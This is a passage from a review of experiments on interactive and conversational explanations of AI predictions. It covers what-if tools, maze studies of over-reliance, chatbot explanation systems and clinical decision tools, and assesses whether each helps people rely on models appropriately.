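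In both crime tasks, participants who had interactive help throughout were more likely to call the assistance useful than those who had static help throughout. The interactive groups took a median of 12 minutes, compared with seven for the others. A developer who relied on user ratings would conclude that the interface worked, although it did not detectably improve decisions.

### Whether the tool reinforced bias

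After the two crime tasks, participants named the three features that had most influenced their own predictions. In the reoffending task, people who had used interactive help named race and sex more often, and the seriousness of the charge less often, than people who had used only static help. In the pretrial task, users of interactive help named age and type of offence more often and previous convictions less often, although previous convictions were one of the three features most correlated with the outcome. Liu and colleagues conclude that interactive explanations may reinforce people's biases.

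That is possible, but the participants may instead have learned from the model. Its designers had included race to study how people used it, and anyone who changed a defendant's race could see the effect on the prediction. Race was also among the three features most closely correlated with reoffending, which the researchers acknowledge might partly justify the choice. The survey can't show whether using the model strengthened participants' prejudice or taught them a pattern. In either case, a tool meant to expose a questionable feature may have led people to give that feature more weight.

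Liu and colleagues also suspected that the interactive tool made people less accurate when they disagreed with the model. People who had interactive help throughout were wrong more often in these cases than people who had only practised with it, but the difference was not significant.

### Knowing what to change

In the pilot study, 15 students either hardly touched the interactive controls or played with them for a long time. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do". The researchers added a demonstration video and a counter of how many cases the user had explored, but participants in the main experiment still had to think of useful changes themselves.

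Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, had 24 people edit pictures of birds and watch how a simulated model's prediction and explanation changed. Each picture had six parts with two options each, and half the participants found the 64 possible combinations overwhelming. In 61 of 72 trials, people tried one edit at a time and undid it before trying the next. This is a sensible way to isolate a feature's effect, but it misses features that matter only in combination. *PRAXA* (2025), an analysis of 141 publications on what-if tools and similar systems, also found that most systems support only single-step changes, although users reason in several steps.

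Six participants used the edits to clear up a misunderstanding of a static explanation. Panigrahi and colleagues did not measure reliance, so the edits may have only helped participants read the explanation correctly.

Liu and colleagues suggest having the system propose informative changes. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach, without the interaction, in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*. Their 236 participants estimated house prices with a model's help. Some saw one set of changes, such as a larger floor area, that would have moved the predicted price past a threshold. Others saw ranges of values that would have done so.

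Later, participants chose for each house whether to use the model's prediction or their own. Those who had seen ranges chose the model's more often than those who had seen no explanation, but those who had seen a single set of changes did not. The increase was probably beneficial on the whole, since people tended to make larger errors when they used their own predictions. However, none of the explanations made people better at guessing the model's prediction for a new house, and there was no sign that people who saw ranges had learned when the model would be wrong. The increase in reliance also disappeared when three of the ten facts about the house were hidden.

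### The cost of checking

By 2023, several experiments had found that explanations failed to reduce over-reliance, and some researchers blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide, not always consciously, whether checking is worth the effort. They state this in words, but a simple version is that a check is worthwhile if

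c < p × q × L

Here c is the time and effort the check takes, p is the chance that the model is wrong, q is the chance that the check reveals the mistake and lets the user correct it, and L is the loss from leaving it uncorrected. People act on their own estimates of these quantities.

Suppose a model is wrong one time in five, a correct answer earns 50 cents, and a check always leads to the correct answer. The check is worth 0.2 × 1 × 50 = 10 cents. Vasconcelos and colleagues usually paid participants $4 for 20 minutes, and at that rate 10 cents pays for 30 seconds. If a correct answer earns one cent, the check is worth 0.2 cents, which pays for 0.6 seconds.

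An explanation can make a prediction easier to check, but this matters only if checking it that way is much less work than the alternatives. People don't need an explanation for a task they can do at a glance, and if they have to read a long argument to check the answer to a reading question, they might as well read the original passage. Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier experiments found no benefit because the explanations saved little or no effort.

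### Five experiments with mazes

The experiments tested the idea on 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time in most of the experiments. In some conditions it also highlighted its route. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake. The experiments measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

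| Change | Size of maze | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route added | 10 × 10 | No detectable difference |
| Highlighted route added | 25 × 25 | No detectable difference |
| Highlighted route added | 50 × 50 | Fell |
| Route written as directions instead of highlighted | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Rose |
| Route turned blue after going through a wall | 50 × 50 | Fell to zero |
| Bonus for a correct answer raised from 1 to 50 cents | 50 × 50 | Fell |

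Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information as the highlighting but took more work to follow and were no better than no explanation. The blue line made mistakes obvious, although only 15 people saw it. Explanations also made people more accurate on the hardest mazes, so people weren't just rejecting more of the AI's suggestions.

In the fifth experiment, participants could solve a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earn 100 credits, or see the route as well and earn fewer. The credits they would give up for the route measured how much they valued it. They gave up about 17 more credits on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

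These results fit the theory well, but those from the medium mazes do not. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that highlighting would reduce over-reliance in the medium mazes, and afterwards suggested that these mazes may not have been hard enough. The estimate was also imprecise, so they could have missed a modest effect. But unless researchers separately measure how much effort checking takes, they can explain almost any failure by saying that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard.

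The experiments also didn't record whether people checked the AI's suggestions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) classifies them as studies of reliance, not verification, because they measured whether people accepted wrong suggestions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* notes that participants didn't give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Some who seemed to over-rely on the AI may have reached the same wrong exit by themselves.

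### When a what-if check is worth making

A highlighted route is especially useful because it proves whether the answer is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that many common applications instead highlight the parts of the input most responsible for a prediction. These highlights don't prove the answer right or wrong, so the chance of catching a mistake, q, is probably much lower. The same is true of most what-if checks. Moving a slider takes seconds, but the check is useless if the user can't tell whether the new prediction makes sense.

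A what-if tool should therefore help most when the user knows enough to recognise a wrong response. A doctor who added asthma to a pneumonia patient's record and saw the predicted risk fall would know that something was wrong. So would someone who deleted "hardware" from a computer science passage and saw its label change from history to computer science. In both cases, a single change reveals a fault that the original prediction may not have shown. One check can also help with many later predictions, because the doctor can be wary whenever a patient has asthma.

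The tool should be of little use when people can easily do the task themselves, when mistakes are rare or have minor consequences, or when informative changes to the inputs are hard to find. It should also be of little use to people who have no independent way to judge how the model responds to a change. This would explain the results for the two crime tasks. An online participant who sees the predicted risk fall as a defendant gets older learns how the model uses age, but has hardly any basis for deciding whether the model is wrong about this defendant. A judge might have a better basis, but Liu and colleagues did not test judges.

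However, the participants spent extra time with the tool and rated it useful. The cost-benefit account is consistent with this because it concerns the benefit people expect, and the participants may have overestimated how much the tool was helping. The account is therefore better at explaining whether people will use a check than whether the check will improve their decisions.

Higher stakes should have a similar limit, because raising L encourages people to check but doesn't make the check more informative. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less over-reliance when the bonus was larger, whereas Johnson's participants, who diagnosed an invented bone disease, took longer when the stakes were higher but were no more accurate. The difference makes sense if following a route through a maze reliably exposes mistakes and looking longer at an ambiguous picture doesn't.

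None of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 described here tested these predictions by varying how much effort a what-if check takes or how clearly it reveals a mistake. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) examined the effort of checking in a computer simulation of people who learn from their colleagues. Under some conditions, this effort was one of the strongest influences on over-reliance. But when the simulated workers could see colleagues accepting answers unchecked, most of them stopped checking, and making checks easier did not reduce the resulting losses. Making colleagues' checks visible worked much better. The simulation used no data from real users, but it raises the possibility that a what-if tool that works for someone alone will go unused in an office where nobody else uses it.

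## Questioning the model in conversation

A what-if tool leaves users to think of a useful change to try, while a conversational explanation system lets them ask a question in ordinary language, such as why a model refused a loan. People like these systems, and a conversation can help them understand an explanation. But in the main experiment that measured reliance, people who questioned a model accepted more of its wrong advice than people who saw only its predictions. Researchers studying ordinary chatbots have found several ways to make people more cautious, but few that help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

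### How a question becomes an explanation

Suppose a bank's model predicts that an applicant is not creditworthy, and a loan officer types "Would a smaller loan change that?" A conversational system handles the question in three steps:

1. It works out what kind of question this is and which details it contains. This one is a what-if question about the loan amount.
2. It picks the matching explanation method and runs it on the model. Here it lowers the loan amount, leaves the applicant's other details alone and gets a new prediction.
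3. It puts the result into words, for example that the prediction stays the same for a loan of 80,000 instead of 120,000.

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents an early example of a system that lets users question a model in conversation. A dialogue engine interprets the question and produces the reply, an execution component constructs the explanation, and a chat interface connects them to the user. In the evaluation, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that they would use TalkToModel over existing systems to understand a disease prediction model, and 85% of machine-learning professionals agreed that it was easier to use. These figures suggest that people would be willing to use the system, but they don't show whether anyone relied on the disease model more sensibly.

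Different questions need different methods. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, matched five questions about loan applications to five methods:

| Question | What the system does |
|---|---|
| How does income affect creditworthiness in general? | Varies income and plots how the predictions change |
| Which features mattered most to this prediction? | Gives each feature a score for how far it supported or opposed the prediction |
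| What is the smallest change that would reverse the prediction? | Searches for a slightly different applicant who would get the opposite answer |
| What if the applicant's details were different? | Runs the model on the edited details |
| Which steps led to this prediction? | Shows a path through a decision tree |

A general-purpose chatbot can answer the same questions without consulting the bank's model. If a loan officer asks why the model refused a loan, the chatbot might write that the applicant's income was too low, because that is a common reason for refusing loans. The model may have ignored income and refused the loan for a bad reason, and the officer couldn't tell this from the wording. An invented reason is therefore most misleading when the model has a fault that the user needs to find.

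Some newer systems combine the two approaches. A language model interprets the question and writes the reply, but the system still runs an explanation method on the predictor. Users can phrase questions as they like, but the language model may choose the wrong method or add claims that the result doesn't support.

### Questioning a loan model

He and colleagues tested several of these arrangements with 306 online participants, who used 11 facts, such as income, loan amount and credit history, to judge whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy. As in the debugging study that He and Gadiraju also worked on, participants answered alone, saw the model's prediction and answered again. They earned £4 plus 5p for each correct decision. The model judged seven of the ten applicants correctly, while people who judged without its help in a pilot study were correct about 60% of the time.

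The control group saw only the prediction. A second group also had a dashboard with a tab for each of the five explanation methods. A third used a chatbot with the same methods, choosing questions from buttons and menus. A fourth used a version of this chatbot that steered them towards the three features they had named as most important to their first answer. The fifth could type any question to a GPT-4-based assistant that ran the same methods. People using the chatbots had to look at at least two kinds of explanation in each conversation.

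| Group | Average minutes | Accuracy | RAIR | RSR | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 22 | 62% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 86% | 85% |
| Menu chatbot | 52 | 67% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 90% | 87% |
| Menu chatbot with steering | 45 | 64% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 85% | 85% |
| Language-model chatbot | 62 | 63% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 87% | 93% |

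The last two columns can be calculated from the accuracy and agreement rates that He and colleagues report, because every participant saw seven right predictions and three wrong ones. Unlike RAIR and RSR, these columns include cases where the participant agreed with the model from the start.

Explanations led people to follow more of the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong. RSR was significantly lower in every group with explanations than in the control group, so over-reliance was worse. Only the ordinary menu chatbot group had a significantly higher RAIR than the control group, but that result did not meet the researchers' stricter threshold for significance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and no group matched the model's own 70%.

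The cases chosen may have made the model's mistakes unusually hard to catch. The model was highly confident in two of its three wrong predictions, so the explanations for those two probably looked as convincing as the explanations for correct predictions. RSR is also a rough measure here because each person saw only three wrong predictions.

The paper's results don't establish its abstract's claim that conversation produced better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. People who used the dashboard and people who used the menu chatbots did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model or how much they trusted it. These three groups did rate the model as more understandable and predictable than the control group did.

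The language-model group did significantly worse than the other groups with explanations on an objective measure of understanding. This measure compared the three features that people said had most influenced their own decision with those that most influenced the model's prediction. It is imperfect because someone who understood the model's reasoning but disagreed with it would also score badly.

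He and colleagues conclude that the language model amplified over-reliance. Its users had a significantly lower RSR than dashboard users, but the difference from menu chatbot users was not significant. The researchers recruited the language model group in a follow-up, so they did not randomly assign people between it and the other four groups. The result is a good reason for concern, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison planned from the start. Trust scores would not have revealed the over-reliance, since they tended to be lower in this group than in the other groups with explanations.

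The conversations suggest one possible cause. The 61 people in the language-model group sent 1,946 messages, or about three each per applicant. Around 40% were based on questions the system suggested, but people also asked for the assistant's opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. An assistant that looks up the model's prediction and repeats it may seem to offer a second opinion, and the user would then count the same evidence twice. He et al. did not test this explanation.

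### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues favour a different account, based on the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. For example, someone may feel sure they know how a zip works until they try to explain it step by step. Similarly, a fluent explanation of a prediction may make users feel they understand the model, so they stop looking for mistakes.

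The study inferred this illusion from its results and did not test it. The main evidence is that people who thought the explanations had improved their understanding tended to have a lower RSR (correlation −0.29). But people who scored higher on the objective measure of understanding also tended to have a lower RSR (−0.30). If false confidence were the cause, people who really understood more should have been less affected. People who were generally readier to trust automation also rated their understanding higher and resisted wrong advice less often, which could explain part of the pattern.

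A direct test would compare how well people think they can predict a model with how well they actually can. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) comes closer. Its 28 participants predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions, with and without the model's self-explanations. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The illusion would produce this pattern, but some of the extra confidence may have come from practice, because the study compared two successive phases.

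### Answers to follow-up questions

The best results for conversation come from experiments on a different task. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023), 120 people judged which of three image classifiers would be most accurate on new pictures. The classifiers made the same predictions for the five pictures shown, so participants had to choose from their explanations. These came from either LIME or Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the prediction. For a Siamese cat, the best classifier used its head and body, while a weaker one also used the background.

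Half the participants then discussed an explanation with a human expert they believed was a chatbot. The others reread the explanation for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation. Everyone then repeated the test.

In a follow-up, *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the expert with a real chatbot called EMCEE. They used a language model that could also process images to generate practice conversations, filtered out statements that appeared false, and trained the model on the rest. Twenty people talked to EMCEE, 20 talked to the original model and 20 read alone. The 2025 results are averages over four explanation methods.

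| Year and explanation | What participants did | Chose the best classifier before | Chose the best classifier after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, LIME | Talked to the hidden expert | 38% | 53% |
| 2023, LIME | Read alone | 37% | 40% |
| 2023, Grad-CAM | Talked to the hidden expert | 82% | 92% |
| 2023, Grad-CAM | Read alone | 81% | 79% |
| 2025, four methods | Talked to EMCEE | 46% | 67% |
| 2025, four methods | Talked to the original model | 46% | 54% |
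| 2025, four methods | Read alone | 45% | 47% |

People who had a conversation also reported better understanding and more trust, but the trust questions were about the explanation method, not the classifier. Their improvement in choosing a classifier is better evidence that they learned something. Participants asked many basic questions, such as what a deep learning model is or what the colours mean, and rereading the same page could not answer them. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of a conversation from that of the extra information it supplied. A well-written list of common questions and answers might have helped as much.

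Both papers describe the choice of classifier as collaboration with AI, but neither measured reliance, because participants never had to decide whether to accept a particular prediction. The researchers also selected pictures for which the better classifiers gave more sensible explanations. Someone who learned that a sensible explanation indicates a good model would do well on this test, but could over-rely on a model that gives a sensible explanation for a wrong answer.

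The chatbot's own errors are a further risk. Three people checked 30 of EMCEE's answers and judged 80% to 87% of them factually correct, depending on the type of question, compared with 70% to 77% for the original model. The filter removed false statements from the training conversations, including a claim that Grad-CAM has no limitations. A user who believed this would have less reason to question its explanations.

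### Finding where a model goes wrong

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation helps people find a model's weaknesses. They reused the bike rental task from the experiment on adjusting forecasts, but trained the model on too little data so that it made recognisable mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. All 42 participants could see charts of how each feature affected the prediction. One group could also question a language model assistant with access to the predictor, while the other had a fixed list of questions and answers.

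Participants practised on 16 cases with feedback, then made new predictions without the assistant or the list. They also answered questions about how the model worked and where its largest errors were. Because they no longer had this help, their answers reflect what they had learned rather than what they could look up.

| | Could question the assistant | Had the fixed list | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
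| Average error in bikes | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model alone |
| Questions about how the model worked | 50% correct | 47% correct | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about where it went wrong | 34% correct | 31% correct | 17% by guessing |

Both groups beat the model, but the assistant made no detectable difference. Kruschel and colleagues suggest that people may not have used it much, or may have learned enough from the charts. They doubt that a much larger sample would change the result. That is too confident, because with so few participants the data are compatible with the assistant giving an advantage of about 15 percentage points on the questions about how the model worked. The study also had no group without help, so people may have beaten the model through feedback and common sense.

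Two further tests concern reliance directly. In *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance*, Lomo and Singh (2025) proposed comparing dialogue with static explanations in a deception-detection task. They expected dialogue to help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. *Interactive XAI in AI-Augmented Decision-Making* (Lomo, Singh and Ray, 2026) shifts the focus to persuasion. It describes an experiment with 100 people judging hotel reviews, designed to test whether dialogue makes a system seem more human and so affects whether people see it as helping or persuading them. The published abstracts give no results for either test.

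### Relying on a chatbot's own answers

Many people now use chatbots that give both the answer and the reasons for it, so there is no separate predictor to question. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three ways to help people rely on such answers appropriately. The 400 participants each answered two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice written by GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong half the time.

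One group saw a reminder to verify the information. A second saw the words about which the model had been uncertain highlighted in red or pink. For a third, the advice supported an answer without stating it, so people had to work out the recommendation themselves. The control group saw ordinary advice. These are the results for the logic questions:

| Advice | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Ratio |
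|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The figures cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. The ratio is the share of right advice people followed divided by the share of wrong advice they followed, so a value of 1 means they couldn't tell the two apart.

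Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced over-reliance, but people also appeared to follow correct advice less often. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04). This evidence is weak because the result came from one of dozens of comparisons, and the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every time. None of the three changes significantly improved final accuracy.

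People's confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had made the right choice. On the logic questions, it rose more when they followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice than when they relied on the advice appropriately. But participants could not ask follow-up questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a conversation would have revealed the mistakes.

Asking a chatbot for its reasons may not help either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Over-reliance was lower when the chatbot linked to sources or its explanations were visibly inconsistent. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that few people inspect the evidence behind such links.

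*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which also used law-school admission questions, reports the most encouraging contrary result. People who saw explanations written by a language model agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right predictions and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% for people who saw only the predictions. The AI was right 60% of the time, so these rates imply accuracy of about 73% with the explanations and 49% with predictions alone. Only the group with language-model explanations was more accurate than the AI, though it still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

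In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, explanations for similar questions brought no improvement. One possible reason for the difference is that the newer explanations, like the highlighted routes in the maze experiments, made mistakes easier to spot, which explanations of loan predictions rarely do.

### When the assistant asks the questions

Chatbots increasingly ask users what they want before answering. These questions should make the answers more useful, but *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that they also lead people to examine the answers less. Each of the 180 participants used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a trip. Every task had three firm requirements. One of the three answers met all of them, and the other two each broke one. Half the participants first answered two questions about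 their preferences.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a right answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Answering questions made people more satisfied with the assistant but did not change their general trust in it. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant's answers matched the preferences of people who had stated them. Everyone else got options chosen at random and so had more personal reasons to ask for changes. People pointed out the broken requirement in 30% of wrong answers, down from 38%, but this difference was not significant.

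Stronger evidence comes from which mistakes people missed. In one task, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it personally. Its answer could respect that preference but give a delivery time of two weeks. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the assistant's answers with a mistake on a topic it had asked about, and pointed out 23% of those mistakes. When the mistake was on another topic, they accepted 43% and pointed out 37%. The questions seem to have reassured people about their topics, rather than drawing attention to them as Zheng and colleagues had thought possible. The comparison isn't perfect, because paragraphs on the other topics still followed a randomly chosen preference, which gave people more reason to look at them again.

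More contact with a chatbot is a poor sign that someone is checking its work. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) compared people's mouse and keyboard activity with how often they accepted wrong recommendations. People who over-relied least tended to read the task carefully at the start, verify the chatbot's response and then work more independently, while those who over-relied most kept going back to its responses throughout.

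## Clinicians working with interactive models

Most participants in the experiments so far were lay people, who often couldn't tell whether a model's answer made sense. Clinicians know what a plausible result looks like, so interaction should help them more. Studies show that clinicians like interactive tools and that health professionals can improve a model's accuracy by editing its training data. But the two evaluations of interactive systems described here that measured diagnostic accuracy found no significant gain. There is also almost no evidence on whether interaction helps clinicians reject wrong advice.

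### Typing in a patient's details

In *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists’ Trust* (Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues, 2024), 47 critical-care physicians in Israel judged three written cases using a simulated system that predicts bacteremia (bacteria in the blood), a common condition in intensive care. They read each case, explored charts of the patient's measurements, requested the prediction and said whether they agreed with it. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three versions of the system.

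| Version | Table shown beside the charts | What the physician did first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ten features that mattered most to the model | Explored the charts |
| 2 | Measurements that clinicians normally use, with normal ranges | Explored the charts |
| 3 | The same as version 2 | Typed in the patient's current measurements |

Physicians' agreement with the system did not differ between the versions. But in a questionnaire afterwards, physicians who rated the system as more interactive trusted it more. After adjustment for other factors, each extra point for interactivity on a seven-point scale was associated with about 0.6 points more trust.

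This correlation doesn't show that interactivity causes trust, because it relies on physicians' ratings of how interactive the system seemed, not on which version the researchers assigned them. Physicians who liked the system may have rated it highly on everything, and those who already trusted it may have explored it more and so found it more interactive. The comparison between versions 2 and 3, which differed only in the typing, is a better test, and it showed no significant difference in trust.

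That comparison is also a weak test of interactive machine learning. Copying numbers from a page doesn't let a physician correct or question anything, and Katzburg and colleagues suggest that some participants may have found it dull. With only 15 or 16 physicians per version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Physicians trusted the model less when they saw its most important features, though the result was borderline (p = 0.05). They may have found these features confusing because clinicians don't usually use them. But version 1 also lacked the table of familiar measurements and normal ranges, so the experiment can't separate the effect of showing the features from the effect of omitting the table.

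### Why agreement is not calibration

Every prediction in the bacteremia experiment was correct, so a physician who accepted all three without thinking would have agreed as often as one who checked each case carefully. The experiment could therefore detect under-reliance, when physicians disagreed with a prediction, but not over-reliance. The physicians also gave no answer before seeing the prediction, so some of the agreement may have been coincidence.

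Interviews with clinicians who used a real system suggest that trust can also depend on whether the model agrees with them. For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 nurses, physicians and other prescribers about CONCERN, which marks hospital patients green, yellow or red by their risk of getting worse. Trust grew when the colour matched the clinician's own impression and fell when it didn't. A clinician who trusts the model only when it agrees with them can't use it to correct their own mistakes. Some clinicians, however, treated the colour as just one piece of information and kept their trust when they disagreed with it.

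A nurse's agreement with CONCERN is also weak evidence that the colour is right, because the model learns from nurses' records. A worried nurse tends to write more notes and check vital signs more often, and these are among the model's inputs. The patient's colour may turn red partly because the nurse is worried. Schwartz and colleagues interviewed one nurse who said that a red score could serve as evidence that a patient needed intervention. If the nurse and a doctor then treat the score and the nurse's concern as independent reasons to act, they count some of the same evidence twice.

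### Searching for similar tissue

A pathologist who is unsure how severe a prostate cancer is may look for similar tissue from patients with a known diagnosis. An image search can find it, but what counts as similar depends on the case. For example, the algorithm might match a large benign gland when the pathologist cares about a small group of fused glands.

*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) presents SMILY, a search tool that lets pathologists redirect the search. They can crop the image to the part that matters, mark results that look right and request more like them, or move a slider to see more or less of a feature such as fused glands.

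The sliders use an embedding, the same kind of numerical description that KeySI used for documents. Pathologists first label images that contain the feature, and a simple classifier finds the direction in which they differ from images without it. The search then starts from

new position = position of the current image + slider setting × direction of the feature

Real positions have 128 numbers, but this example uses two for simplicity. If the current image is at (3, 5) and the direction for fused glands is (2, −1), a setting of 0.5 moves the search to (4, 4.5). SMILY then shows the images closest to that point. The neural network behind the search stays the same, so this varies the input rather than training the model.

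Independent pathologists judged that the sliders increased the presence of the chosen feature in 99% of cases. Twelve pathologists then each examined three prostate images with SMILY and three with an ordinary image search. Cai and colleagues chose images on which pathologists had previously disagreed.

| Average rating from 1 to 7 | SMILY | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 4.7 | 3.7 |
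| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Trust in the system's capability | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Would continue using it | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All 12 participants preferred SMILY, but neither the accuracy of their diagnoses (p = 0.55) nor their confidence (p = 0.7) differed significantly between interfaces. With only 36 diagnoses per interface, the study could easily have missed a 20-percentage-point difference in accuracy. Accuracy is also harder to interpret because the study used difficult images, and experts had disagreed about the right answers.

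How the pathologists used the tools is more encouraging. When the search returned something odd, they wondered whether the algorithm was wrong or they had missed something. Some cropped out the part of the image they suspected had caused the result and searched again. Checks like this should improve reliance, because a pathologist can recognise a bad match by looking at it.

The same tools could also mislead people. A pathologist who suspects a severe cancer can keep adjusting the search until it returns severe cancers, then take the results as confirmation. One participant worried about "injecting too much of my interpretation" into the search. Cai and colleagues found no sign that decisions got worse, but their study was probably too small to rule it out.

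### Choosing the next test for sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. The standard blood culture takes at least eight hours, so doctors often have to start treatment before they have the result. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that five physicians and a nurse all said they ignored a sepsis alert in Epic, a widely used system for electronic health records.

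The six clinicians complained that the alert gave too many false alarms and often fired hours after they had recognised the sepsis. One emergency physician said, "I already know that, and I've already been treating them." A better explanation wouldn't have made these late warnings useful. The alert could explain its score, but only one of the six knew this, because the explanation was hidden deep in the interface.

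Zhang and colleagues designed SepsisLab to help earlier, when clinicians are still deciding which tests to order. It predicts the risk of sepsis over the next four hours, shows how uncertain that prediction is, and recommends up to five missing laboratory tests. It ranks each test by how much the result should reduce the uncertainty:

expected reduction = U − average of Uₖ

U is the current spread of the model's predictions across plausible values for the missing results. To evaluate a test, the program simulates 500 possible results and averages the spread that would remain after each (Uₖ). Suppose the current spread is 15 percentage points. If a lactate test would leave an average spread of 6 points and a white blood cell count would leave 11, the reductions are 9 and 4, so the program recommends lactate first. The clinician can select one or both tests and see the expected effect on the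 prediction before ordering anything.

The method worked well on old hospital records. The model's AUC was 0.79 without laboratory results, 0.89 with the 9.6% of results that the program selected, and 0.90 with all of them. This test evaluated only the algorithm, so it doesn't show how clinicians would perform when using it.

The test that is most informative for the model may not be the most useful for the patient. If a doctor would give antibiotics at any risk above 20%, and every plausible prediction is between 40% and 80%, a test that narrows the range won't change that decision. The recommendations would be more useful if they accounted for which results could change the treatment.

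The same six clinicians evaluated SepsisLab in sessions of about half an hour, thinking aloud as they tried it on records from ten patients and answering questions. All six liked the test recommendations, and some said the system felt less like a competitor, which suggests the new design addressed their complaints. But the researchers did not measure diagnostic accuracy, reliance or which tests clinicians would actually order, and people who helped shape a tool may be more likely than others to praise it.

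### More confidence without more accuracy

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complete system, AICare, with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. AICare shows how a patient's predicted risk has changed between visits. Clinicians can open each risk factor to see the measurements behind it, compare the patient with others and read a recommendation written by a language model. The participants worked on cases both with and without AICare.

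With AICare, clinicians reported less mental workload (p = 0.023) and more confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.018), but their accuracy was about the same. Lower workload is a benefit if accuracy holds up, but the extra confidence could make clinicians slower to reconsider a wrong diagnosis.

Senior clinicians examined the data behind the predictions more actively, often to challenge the model's reasoning. Junior clinicians interacted with the model less and used it more to organise their own analysis. Zhu and colleagues consider both approaches useful, but the difference is a concern for reliance if junior clinicians are both less able to spot the model's mistakes and less likely to look for them. The study had too few participants to show whether the extra checking by senior clinicians caught more errors.

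### Changing the training data

In these systems, clinicians explored a prediction but did not change the model. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) let 74 health professionals change a type 2 diabetes prediction model by editing its training data. They recruited doctors, nurses and paramedics online, including some still in training, and 60 of the 74 were under 30.

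The data had faults that someone with medical knowledge might notice. For example, many values were zero, which is plausible for number of pregnancies but not for a living patient's blood pressure. Half the participants used manual steering, choosing which features to keep and setting upper and lower limits for each. The other half used automated steering, in which the program identified problems, showed the likely effect of correcting them and let participants choose which corrections to apply. Everyone had ten minutes and could retrain the model several times.

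| | Manual steering | Automated steering |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who made the model more accurate | 84% | 67% |
| Average share of attempts that improved accuracy | 71% | 51% |
| Change in trust | Not significant | Not significant |

Manual steering produced significantly better models. The reported test statistic implies that a randomly chosen model from the manual group would outperform one from the automated group about 77% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Manual steering took more clicks, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many times they retrained the model.

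It is less clear that medical knowledge made the difference. The study had no group of lay people given the same controls, and participants could keep trying until the accuracy score rose, which could produce overfitting, as with the film-review classifier. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend checks by AI specialists. A test on patients from another hospital would be more convincing.

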